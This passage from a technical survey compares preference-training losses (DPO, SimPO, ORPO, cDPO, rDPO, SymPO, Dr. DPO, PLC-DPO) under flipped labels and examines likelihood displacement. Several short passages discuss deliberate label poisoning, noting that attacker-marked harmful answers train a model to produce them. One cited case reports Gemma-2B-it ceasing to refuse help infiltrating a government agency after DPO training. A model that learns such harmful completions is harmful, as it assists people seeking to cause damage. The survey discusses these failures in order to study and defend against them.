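A margin of 29 per token is far outside the range of healthy training, because it would make a typical chosen token about six trillion times as probable as a typical rejected one. SimPO's recommended settings give a target margin of roughly 0.2 to 0.75. In Hong and colleagues' ORPO run, the average log-probability of rejected responses fell below −4 only once the model was overfitting. Even if the model had given the chosen responses a probability of 1, the margin would have been just over 4.

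TPO-S pushes the margin up with a weight of $\sigma(-\delta) - \epsilon$, compared with $\sigma(-\delta)$ without smoothing. At a margin of 1 per token, the weight is 0.44 with smoothing and 0.49 without, and at a margin of 4 it is 0.36 and 0.41. In the range where models still write good text, smoothing weakens the push by about a tenth, and Adam largely cancels such a uniform change. With SimPO's usual $\beta$ of 2, the settling point would be only about 1.5 beyond the target margin, where smoothing could matter.

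Xu and colleagues varied the label smoothing $\epsilon$ on UltraFeedback and found that the final margin fell steadily as $\epsilon$ rose, from 1,605 at 1% to 341 at 20%. The theory also predicted a fall, from 46 to 14 per token, but they don't state the units of their measured margins. If the measured margins are per token, they are at least 20 times the predictions. If they are totals for whole responses, the 832 measured at $\epsilon = 0.05$ would match the predicted 29 per token only for responses of about 29 tokens, and for longer responses the per-token margin would be below the prediction. Any run has a finite margin after 5,000 steps, so these measurements don't show that any of the margins had settled. Accuracy stayed between 49% and 52% throughout.

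On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, TPO-S had the highest average for all three models over five seeds:

| Method | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPO-S | 66.8% | 61.4% | 76.5% |
| TPO-H | 66.4% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| SimPO | 66.5% | 60.9% | 73.9% |
| DPO | 65.1% | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 64.1% | 59.8% | 70.6% |
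| IPO | 64.2% | 59.7% | 70.3% |

TPO-S's lead over SimPO is clear on Ministral, borderline on Qwen and within random variation on DeepSeek. Smoothing lowered DPO's score on every model. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the reference model already bounds DPO's margins, but under their own theorem those margins grow without limit. TPO-S and SimPO probably differed in more than smoothing, because the SimPO baseline used a target margin of 1.0 and otherwise default settings. In a separate test that began with an SFT stage, TPO-S ranked preference pairs no better than SimPO.

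The paper presents TPO-S as a usable setting, not as the best available loss. The models in the table were trained on UltraFeedback without extra label flips, so their scores are not evidence that TPO-S tolerates wrong labels.

### How much random noise training can tolerate

Im and Li prove that preference training can survive a high rate of random flips if the data are well separated. In their model, prompts fall into two clusters, each a cloud of embedding vectors around its own direction. One cluster prefers response A and the other prefers B. With $N$ pairs and a number $\gamma$ that measures how tight the clusters are, the theorem covers flip rates up to

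$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

With high probability, the share of new pairs that the policy misranks is at most $c\,\exp\!\big(-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))\big)$, where $d$ is the dimension of the embeddings and $c$ is a constant. The correct labels outnumber the flipped ones by $(1-2\epsilon)N$ on average, while random fluctuations grow only like $\sqrt{N}$, so the tolerable flip rate approaches one half as $N$ increases. The data needed grow at least as fast as $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, so raising the flip rate from 25% to 45% requires about 25 times as many pairs. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the expected error is one half.

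The guarantee weakens quickly for loose clusters. With 512 dimensions, the exponent is about −102 when $\gamma$ is 2 but only −0.75 when it is 1/8, so the bound is almost useless. The theorem also covers only an early phase of training and independent errors. A similar bound holds for near-ties, but not for systematic bias or deliberate flips.

Im and Li checked the theory on synthetic clusters with up to 2,000 training points and 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. As the flip rate rose, accuracy stayed high at first and then fell towards 50%, with the fall coming at higher flip rates when the clusters were tighter or the dataset larger. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about AI behaviour from Anthropic. Statements about willingness to make acausal trades were well separated in the model's embeddings, and accuracy on them stayed high at higher flip rates than it did on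 statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. An instruction-tuned version separated both sets better and was more robust to flipped labels, while a 3-billion-parameter model was less robust.

These results give no reason to prefer one member of the GPO family over another. The theorem covers the logistic, squared and hinge losses, and neither the tolerable flip rate nor the exponent depends on which loss is used. It covers about eight times as many training steps for DPO as for IPO at the same $\beta$, but that difference reflects a limit of the proof, not a difference in robustness. In the experiments, DPO, IPO and SLiC followed the same pattern.

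*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports a similar curve for generated text. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

### Why a flipped label costs ORPO more

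When a label is flipped, DPO trains the model to prefer the worse response, but correct labels on similar pairs counteract this through the same loss. ORPO's SFT term has no such correction because it only raises the likelihood of the response labelled chosen.

Suppose the 20-token response in the example pair really is better and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The table shows how strongly one ORPO update pushes each response's average log-probability.

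| | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | +1.085 | −0.104 |
| Flipped label | −0.029 | +1.036 |

When the label is flipped, the SFT term supplies 1 of the 1.036 units of upward push on the worse response. Averaged over many such pairs, the push on the worse response becomes positive once more than about 9% of labels are flipped. At a 20% flip rate, the average push is +0.12 on the worse response and +0.86 on the better one. At the start of training, DPO's average push on the worse response is negative for any flip rate below 50%.

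The better response still gains more than the worse one, so ORPO can learn the right order from noisy data, but it also learns to write some of the worse answers. CPO has the same weakness because it also includes an SFT term on the chosen response. The harm depends on the type of error. If the responses in a mislabelled pair are nearly tied, the model imitates an answer almost as good as the other, but if an attacker has marked harmful answers as chosen, the SFT term trains the model to produce them.

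## Losses built to tolerate wrong labels

Some methods change the preference loss so that a wrong label does less damage. Others keep DPO's loss but give suspect pairs less weight or reverse their labels. Most of the theory assumes that labels are flipped at random, at a rate $\epsilon$ below one half. In this section, $z$ is the scaled margin $\beta m$ and $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ is DPO's loss, so flipping a pair's label changes its loss from $\ell(z)$ to $\ell(-z)$.

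### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing to DPO:

$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}}(z) = (1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z) + \epsilon\,\ell(-z)$$

For a single label, this loss is lowest at the margin where DPO settles when a share $\epsilon$ of labels is flipped. With $\epsilon$ at 0.3 and $\beta$ at 0.1, that margin is 8.5. A policy that memorises individual labels therefore stops at a margin of 8.5 in favour of a wrong label, whereas under DPO the margin would keep growing.

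Smoothing has the opposite effect if the policy treats similar pairs alike, because their labels already conflict 30% of the time and smoothing adds more conflict. The policy reaches the same result as DPO would if $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, or 42%, of the labels were wrong. Its margin settles at 3.2, compared with 8.5 for DPO on the same data. cDPO protects against memorising wrong labels, but it doesn't undo the effect of noise on the average across similar pairs.

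Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, does undo it:

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(z) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z) - \epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

A pair contributes $\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(z)$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and $\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(-z)$ with probability $\epsilon$. In the average, the two $\ell(-z)$ terms cancel and leave

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2 - \epsilon^2}{1-2\epsilon}\;\ell(z) = \ell(z)$$

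For any policy, the corrected loss on noisy data exactly equals DPO's loss on clean data on average, but flipped labels add more noise to its gradient. The corrected loss pushes the margin towards the recorded label with strength $\sigma(-z) + \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$, so the difference between the gradients from a correct label and a flipped one is $1/(1-2\epsilon)$ times as large as in DPO. That factor is 2.5 at a flip rate of 0.3 and 5 at 0.4. Averaging out 2.5 times as much noise takes about six times as many pairs.

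The correction also requires the true flip rate, which developers rarely know. Suppose a developer sets $\epsilon$ to 0.3 and people would agree on every pair if nobody made mistakes. If the true rate is 0.2, the average push is $\sigma(-z) + 0.25$, which stays above 0.25 however confident the policy becomes. If the true rate is 0.4, the average push is $\sigma(-z) - 0.25$, so the margin stops growing at 11. Because the loss has no lower limit on any single pair, a policy that memorises labels can also keep reducing it by growing more confident in the wrong ones.

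### Dr. DPO and ROPO

Dr. DPO needs no flip rate. For $n$ pairs its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\ell(z_i)/\beta'}\right)$$

Dr. DPO is named after distributionally robust optimisation, which usually prepares for the worst case by giving more weight to high-loss examples, but Dr. DPO gives them less. It multiplies each pair's DPO gradient by a factor proportional to $\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}$, so at the usual $\beta'$ of 1, the factor for a pair with $z = -3$ is one-twentieth of the factor for a pair with $z = 3$. This weighting is based on the assumption that a label is more likely to be wrong when it conflicts with the policy's ranking.

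ROPO relies on the same premise. Its full procedure alternates training with filtering out suspect pairs, but its loss can also stand alone. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, write it as

$$\ell_{\text{ROPO}}(z) = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\ell(z) + \frac{4\alpha^2}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-z)$$

With $\alpha$ at 14, the weights are 0.25 and 3.48. DPO pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly, whereas ROPO's push peaks at 1 near $z = 0$ and falls to about 0.25 for badly misranked pairs.

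The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the scaled margin up when $\beta$ is 0.1. The last column is for the loss $\sigma(-z)$ on its own.

| Margin | DPO | cDPO, $\epsilon$ = 0.3 | rDPO, $\epsilon$ = 0.3 | ROPO, $\alpha$ = 14 | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.70 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| −7 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
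| 7 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The Adam optimiser largely cancels differences in overall size between columns, so the pattern within each column matters more.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) optimise for the worst case in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. Their method handles rankings of several responses, and with two responses its loss is $(1-\rho)\,\ell(z) + \rho\max\{\ell(z), \ell(-z)\}$. When the policy ranks a pair as labelled, this is the cDPO loss with $\epsilon = \rho$. When the policy ranks the pair the other way, the recorded label is already the worst case, so the loss is the same as DPO's. The method therefore limits overconfidence, but a wrong label that the policy disagrees with has as much effect as it does in DPO.

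### Why a symmetric loss preserves the order of solutions

Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO), by Nishimori and colleagues, uses losses for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$. Two such losses, both with $K = 1$, are the sigmoid loss $\sigma(-z)$ and the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at $z = -1$ to 0 at $z = 1$ and is flat elsewhere.

Let $R$ be a policy's average loss with correct labels. With random flips, its average loss is

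$$\tilde{R} = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(z)] + \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(-z)] = (1-\epsilon)R + \epsilon(K - R) = (1-2\epsilon)R + \epsilon K$$

The noisy loss is the clean loss multiplied by $1-2\epsilon$, plus a constant. Since $1-2\epsilon$ is positive, a policy with a lower clean loss also has a lower noisy loss, so the same policy minimises both. Unlike rDPO, the method doesn't require knowing $\epsilon$.

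DPO's loss lacks this property because $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ grows with the size of the margin. Compare two policies, one with $z = 3$ on every pair and one with $z = 1$:

| | Clean loss | Loss with 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $z = 3$ | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| DPO, $z = 1$ | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Sigmoid, $z = 3$ | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Sigmoid, $z = 1$ | 0.27 | 0.41 |

With clean labels, both losses favour the first policy. With flips, DPO's loss favours the second and the sigmoid loss still favours the first.

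But both policies rank every pair correctly, so this reversal concerns only confidence. If a policy can set each pair's margin freely, DPO's optimal margins under random flips also have the right sign. Symmetry matters more when the policy can't fit every pair and must fit some at the expense of others, because DPO may then lead to a different compromise on noisy data than on clean data. The proof compares expected losses, so we can conclude little from it about a model that memorises a finite set of labels.

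Dr. DPO is closely related to the sigmoid loss. When $\beta'$ is 1, $e^{-\ell(z)}$ equals $\sigma(z)$, so Dr. DPO's loss is the negative logarithm of the average of $\sigma(z)$. Minimising this over the whole dataset is the same as minimising the average sigmoid loss. Developers compute Dr. DPO's loss batch by batch, which rescales each batch's gradient but leaves the relative weights of the examples within it unchanged.

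### When one-sided noise reduces to random flips

Suppose annotators wrongly reject the first-listed response at a rate $\epsilon_p$ and the second-listed one at a different rate $\epsilon_n$. The margin only changes sign when the two responses swap places, so swapping them and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged. One can therefore imagine swapping a random half of the pairs. If the first response is really better in a share $\pi_p$ of pairs, errors in both directions now occur at the same rate,

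$$\bar\epsilon = \pi_p\,\epsilon_p + (1-\pi_p)\,\epsilon_n$$

With $\pi_p$ at 0.8, $\epsilon_p$ at 0 and $\epsilon_n$ at 0.5, this is 10%.

The argument needs one more premise, that the order of the two responses is unrelated to what they say. An annotator who tends to pick whichever response comes first satisfies this premise if the order is random, but Nishimori and colleagues' own example, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, does not. Suppose GPT-4's answer always comes first and really is better in 80% of pairs. The average error rate is 20%, but every pair that GPT-3.5 should have won has the wrong label. GPT-4's answer wins every time, so no loss can recover those preferences from the labels. The chance of error therefore has to be the same for every pair, in addition to the average rates being equal.

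### From the right order to a better policy

A symmetric loss can recover which response is better without recovering the size of the difference. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough to improve on the reference model. Let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the factor by which training changes a response's probability. Its average under the reference model is 1, so the change in average true reward is

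$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(w, r)$$

If $w$ increases with reward, the covariance is positive. For example, if three equally likely responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, factors of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 raise the average reward from 1 to 1.13.

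The guarantee is fairly weak because it covers only some improvement over the reference model, which may be no greater than DPO's. It also depends on ranking all responses to a prompt correctly, so the theorem assumes that any pair could appear in the data. A typical dataset compares only two responses per prompt, and both can lose probability to a worse response, as with DPO.

### What symmetric losses give up

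Like KTO's loss, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even if only 51% of people prefer the first response. A fully trained SymPO policy would therefore favour that response as strongly as if everyone preferred it. The ramp loss stops falling once the margin reaches 10, but this limit is the same whether 51% or 99% of people agree.

Like KTO, symmetric losses can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a hard pair. The ramp loss has zero gradient below a margin of −10, so a pair that gets there can recover only through updates for other pairs. Without a reference model, hard pairs are at a disadvantage from the start. The example pair, which SimPO ranks wrongly, has $z = -1.7$ when $\beta$ is 2. The initial gradient with respect to $z$ would have magnitude 0.13 with the sigmoid loss and 0.85 with the logistic loss.

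Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real errors depend on content and are more common between similar responses. If pair $i$ has its own error rate $\epsilon_i$, the noisy total weights its clean loss by $1-2\epsilon_i$. Near-ties then count for less, which may do little harm. But if a shared bias pushes the error rate above one half for some kind of pair, the weight becomes negative and training favours the wrong order for every pair of that kind.

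### Which proofs carry over to other objectives

The symmetric-loss proof requires only that flipping a label changes the sign of $z$, so it works for any difference between two scores, including summed log-probabilities, per-token averages and ORPO's log-odds. It fails when SimPO's target margin is added, because the losses for the two possible labels no longer have a constant sum. With a target of 1, the sigmoid losses add up to 1.46 at $z = 0$ and 1.10 at $z = 3$. A symmetric version of SimPO therefore requires $\gamma = 0$.

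An SFT term also breaks the symmetry, since its losses on the original and swapped pairs sum to $-\log P_w - \log P_l$, which is not constant. Replacing ORPO's logistic penalty with a symmetric one would still leave the SFT term training the model to copy whichever response the label favours. rDPO's correction works for the complete ORPO loss, because the averaging argument holds for any loss that can also be computed on the swapped pair. At a flip rate of 0.3, however, the corrected SFT term is $-1.75\log P_w + 0.75\log P_l$, which has no lower limit because the rejected response's probability can always fall further.

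KTO's loss is computed on single responses rather than on the difference between two. If the weights for "desirable" and "undesirable" are equal, the losses for the two labels add up to a constant, so the ordering result holds when both labels flip at the same rate. It fails if the weights are unequal. The argument about one-sided noise fails whatever the weights, because there is no second response to swap with. If users click thumbs-down too readily, the bias doesn't average out.

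With a reference-free score, ranking the better response higher doesn't guarantee that the policy has improved on the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes the better of two responses 90% of the time and the trained policy writes it 60% of the time. The policy still gives the better response a higher log-probability than the worse one, but its average reward is lower than the reference model's.

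### Reweighting and relabelling pairs

Multiplying DPO's gradient by $\sigma(z)$ gives the gradient of the sigmoid loss. SymPO with the sigmoid loss is therefore DPO with each pair's gradient weighted by how strongly the policy agrees with the pair's label. Methods that set the weights separately can use evidence other than the policy's agreement.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) works out how labels would have to be weighted to restore the optimum DPO would reach with clean labels. If labels favouring one response get weight $g^+$ and labels favouring the other get $g^-$, DPO's optimal scaled margin shifts by $\log(g^+/g^-)$. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and 20% of labels are flipped, so that 74% of labels favour A. To restore the clean optimum, labels for A need 3.2 times the weight of labels for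 B. Choosing that ratio requires knowing which response people prefer, which the noisy labels obscure.

PACMR-DPO approximates the weights with a small network whose inputs are the sum and the difference of the two implicit rewards. It trains this network to make the policy's preferences consistent when software translates a prompt into Chinese and back. On Reddit summaries with 20% of pairs flipped, the average weight was 0.33 for flipped pairs and 0.72 for the rest, which cuts the effective flip rate to about 10%. On HH-RLHF with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.50 and 0.52, so the method barely distinguished flipped pairs from the rest.

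*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), which tests how fragile each pair's margin is. It shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, measures how far each pair's margin falls, and gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. GAPO uses SimPO's per-token margins, and the extra calculation roughly doubles the time per step. After one epoch with 20% of labels flipped, flipped pairs had 16.9% less weight than clean ones. This lowers the effective flip rate only from 20% to about 17%, so the reweighting is unlikely to explain a large gain.

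*PLC-DPO* can reverse a label. After a short period of ordinary DPO, it compares each pair's margin with a running average. A pair far above the average keeps its label, one far below is trained mostly with its label reversed, and one near the average also gets some weight on a loss that pulls its margin towards zero. This can recover information from a wrong label, but it may also train the policy towards the wrong answer on a hard pair whose label is correct, whereas SymPO would only ignore that pair.

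The paper's checks on this risk give mixed results. With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight on reversing a label was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for unflipped ones. A second test concentrated the flips on hard pairs. There, a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher reversal weight than a randomly chosen unflipped pair only 29% of the time with 5% flips, 49% with 20% and 59% with 30%. The method was therefore worse than chance at spotting these errors with 5% flips, and about as good as chance with 20%.

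Other methods use separate evidence to find suspect labels. PerpCorrect compares the perplexity of the two responses under a language model. Yang and colleagues' Trim-K, designed for deliberate attacks, removes the $K$ pairs with the largest impact, whether or not their labels seem wrong. A pair's impact is how far reversing it would shift the gradient, and $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips. For a log-linear policy with feature vectors of length at most 1, removing these pairs changes the clean gradient by at most $4\beta K/N$ for $N$ pairs. Flips among the remaining pairs can add at most $K/(N-K)$ times the largest remaining impact. These bounds hold whichever labels the attacker flips, but the removed pairs are those whose responses differ most, which may also be the most informative. A softer version only reduces their weight.

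### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. Every method ran for one epoch with the same learning rate and $\beta$ at 0.1. cDPO and rDPO also received the true flip rate. GPT-4o-mini compared the answers with reference responses on 1,024 prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent.

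| Method | HH-RLHF, no flips | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO (loss only) | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

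Plain DPO did at least as well as cDPO and rDPO almost everywhere. The sigmoid loss led DPO by 5.2 points on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, but it already led by 3.0 points with no added flips, so less than half of the 5.2-point lead reflects greater robustness to the added flips. Label errors already in UltraFeedback may account for some of the 3.0 points. Each score used ten random seeds, which varied the sampling of responses but not the training run.

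The rDPO scores are also in doubt because the paper's appendix has a sign error in the rDPO loss, and the code may have had it too. If it did, the rDPO row shows results for a rescaled cDPO. The appendix also swaps cDPO's two weights, but the code can't have done so, because cDPO would then have learned reversed preferences from the clean data.

The differences were larger in a simpler test, where the researchers trained a small image network to judge which of two handwritten digits was larger. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 58.3% with the logistic loss, 68.8% with the sigmoid and 70.8% with the ramp. The network made 100 passes through 10,000 pairs, so it had far more opportunity to memorise wrong labels than a language model trained for one epoch.

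Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch, again with $\beta$ at 0.1 and the same learning rate throughout. GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers to 800 prompts with those of plain DPO trained on the same flipped data. A score of 1 means the method matched DPO, and 2 would mean it won every comparison.

| Method | Summaries, 20% | 30% | 40% | HH-RLHF, 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
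| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| IPO | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| DPO weighted by $\sigma(z)$ | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| PACMR-DPO | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

cDPO did worse than plain DPO in every column even though it was given the true flip rate, as expected from the double-counting argument. Dr. DPO and DPO weighted by $\sigma(z)$ scored almost the same on summaries, which fits the fact that the two are nearly equivalent when $\beta'$ is 1. The learned weights clearly beat the fixed $\sigma(z)$ weighting in only two of the six columns.

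Some of the apparent robustness in this table may be weaker regularisation. With flipped labels, the methods that beat DPO (rDPO, Dr. DPO and the sigmoid weighting) let margins grow larger than DPO does, while the methods that lost to it (cDPO and IPO) settle at smaller margins. A smaller $\beta$ would also let DPO's margins grow, but neither Qu and colleagues nor Nishimori and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for DPO.

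*PLC-DPO* tested Qwen2.5-7B on two further datasets. All methods used a $\beta$ of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.00001 and one epoch of training. The baselines used their published settings, and PLC-DPO used the most aggressive of three presets. The scores are win rates in per cent against DPO trained on the same data, as judged by a reward model and averaged over three benchmarks.

| Method | Nectar, no flips | 20% | 30% | ORPO-mix, no flips | 20% | 30% |
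|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 46.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.9 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |

Without added label flips, no method clearly beat plain DPO on either dataset, and ROPO did much worse on Nectar. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO and ROPO both beat plain DPO by large and similar margins. The paper reports low scores for "rDPO", but it cites a paper on length regularisation for that baseline, so those scores may be for a different method with a similar name.

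In a smaller test, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with PLC-DPO answered the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, and the judge compared its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels. PLC-DPO won 67% of the time with 5% of labels flipped, 71% with 20% and 62% with 30%. The rise at 20% is probably chance, since more noise is unlikely to have helped. Scores on this benchmark vary a lot between training runs. Three plain DPO runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, each with a different seed, had an average win rate of 41% against one fixed DPO run, with a standard deviation of 8 points.

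Cho and colleagues tested label noise that depends on content. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with labels flipped either at random or according to length, in favour of shorter responses. The scores are the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly.

| Method | No flips | Random, 20% | Random, 40% | By length, 20% | By length, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 62.9% | 57.0% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
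| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 49.2% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 64.9% | 59.8% | 58.3% | 52.0% |

GAPO had the highest accuracy with random label flips, but it already led without them. DPO lost the least accuracy when 40% of labels were flipped, dropping 6.3 points compared with 7.0 for GAPO and 7.4 for Dr. DPO. The pattern was similar for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where randomly flipping 20% of labels lowered GAPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.7% to 27.8% and SimPO's from 32.1% to 25.1%. Dr. DPO scored 27.4% with flips, but GAPO's scores varied too much between training seeds to tell the two methods apart.

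Flipping labels by length reversed the order of DPO and Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, while DPO stayed just above half. The likely reason is that the policy learned the length bias, and Dr. DPO then gave less weight to the correct labels that conflicted with it. The sigmoid loss uses the same weights as Dr. DPO with $\beta'$ at 1, so SymPO may well fail in the same way, but Nishimori and colleagues tested their language models only with random flips.

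## When the preference margin improves and the generated text does not

To test robustness to wrong labels, Cho and colleagues counted how many held-out pairs each model ranked correctly. This measure takes little compute because the model only scores existing text. But training can make a model better at ranking responses and worse at writing them, even when every label is correct.

### Margins, ranking accuracy and text quality

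The training margin is the average preference margin on the pairs the policy trains on. Held-out ranking accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response scores higher by any amount. Text quality concerns the responses the policy itself generates, which a person, a reward model or another language model must judge.

Margins and ranking accuracy also depend on which score the researcher uses, so DPO and SimPO give different results for the example pair. Both the margin and the accuracy compare responses already in a dataset, whereas the quality of generated text depends on the probability of every response the policy might write.

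### How a chosen response loses probability

In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO on 100 pairs. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, while their margin over the rejected responses grew from 11.7 to 128.6. The log-probability of the rejected responses must have fallen from about −259 to −437. Researchers call it likelihood displacement when chosen responses become less likely even as the margin grows.

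This can happen because, as with ORPO, both responses depend on the same parameters. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. A DPO update on one pair moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so for a small step

$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;\propto\; \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \text{change in margin} \;\propto\; \|g_w - g_l\|^2$$

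The margin can't fall, but the chosen response loses probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger. If the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8, the chosen log-probability falls by 0.6 and the rejected one by 2.4, so the margin grows by 1.8, in units that depend on the step size.

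Similar responses tend to have similar gradients. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) traces displacement to pairs whose responses have similar internal representations, and introduces a score for finding them. The lost probability can go to a response with the opposite meaning. In *ComPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raises the probability of "Yes". They also describe a case in which Gemma-2B-it initially refused a request for help infiltrating a government agency, but complied after DPO moved probability away from its refusals. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, filtering out the most similar pairs prevented this kind of failure.

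The probability can also go to outputs that the model already favoured, an effect that *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls squeezing. The margin doesn't determine which of these happens. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes the theory of displacement as still incomplete.

### When displacement does no harm

A response of several hundred tokens has almost no probability to begin with, so losing it matters only if similar text, or the text that replaces it, is affected too. Some displacement is even unavoidable. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) considers a reference model that developers have fine-tuned on the chosen responses until it matches their distribution. Averaged over those responses, the implicit reward is then

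$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

which is never positive. Any policy that differs from the reference model, including a better one, must make the chosen responses less likely on average. In an experiment without SFT before DPO, the average showed little trend and the chosen responses' implicit rewards stayed above zero.

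The fall may also come from a few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured how DPO changed each token's log-probability. For Llama-3.1-8B, most changes were within 2.5 units, but the largest fall in a response was typically about 10. For Mistral-7B, the paper's figures imply that 4.9% of tokens accounted for about two-thirds of the net fall. A fall of 10 on one token makes that exact response about 22,000 times less likely, but the model can still write a nearly identical response with a different word in that place.

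### ECHO: good ranking and collapsed text

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) studied training runs in which displacement ended in unusable text. Their main loss ranks a list of four responses by average log-probability per token, without a reference model. With two responses, this loss is SimPO's loss without the target margin. They mostly set $\beta$ to 0.12, about one-twentieth of SimPO's usual value.

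Llama-2-7B was first trained on 5,383 lists of driving decisions, each ordered by how severe the physical consequences would be. After three passes over the data, the model picked the best response in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of the text it generated was degenerate, mostly repetitions of the meaningless token "textt".

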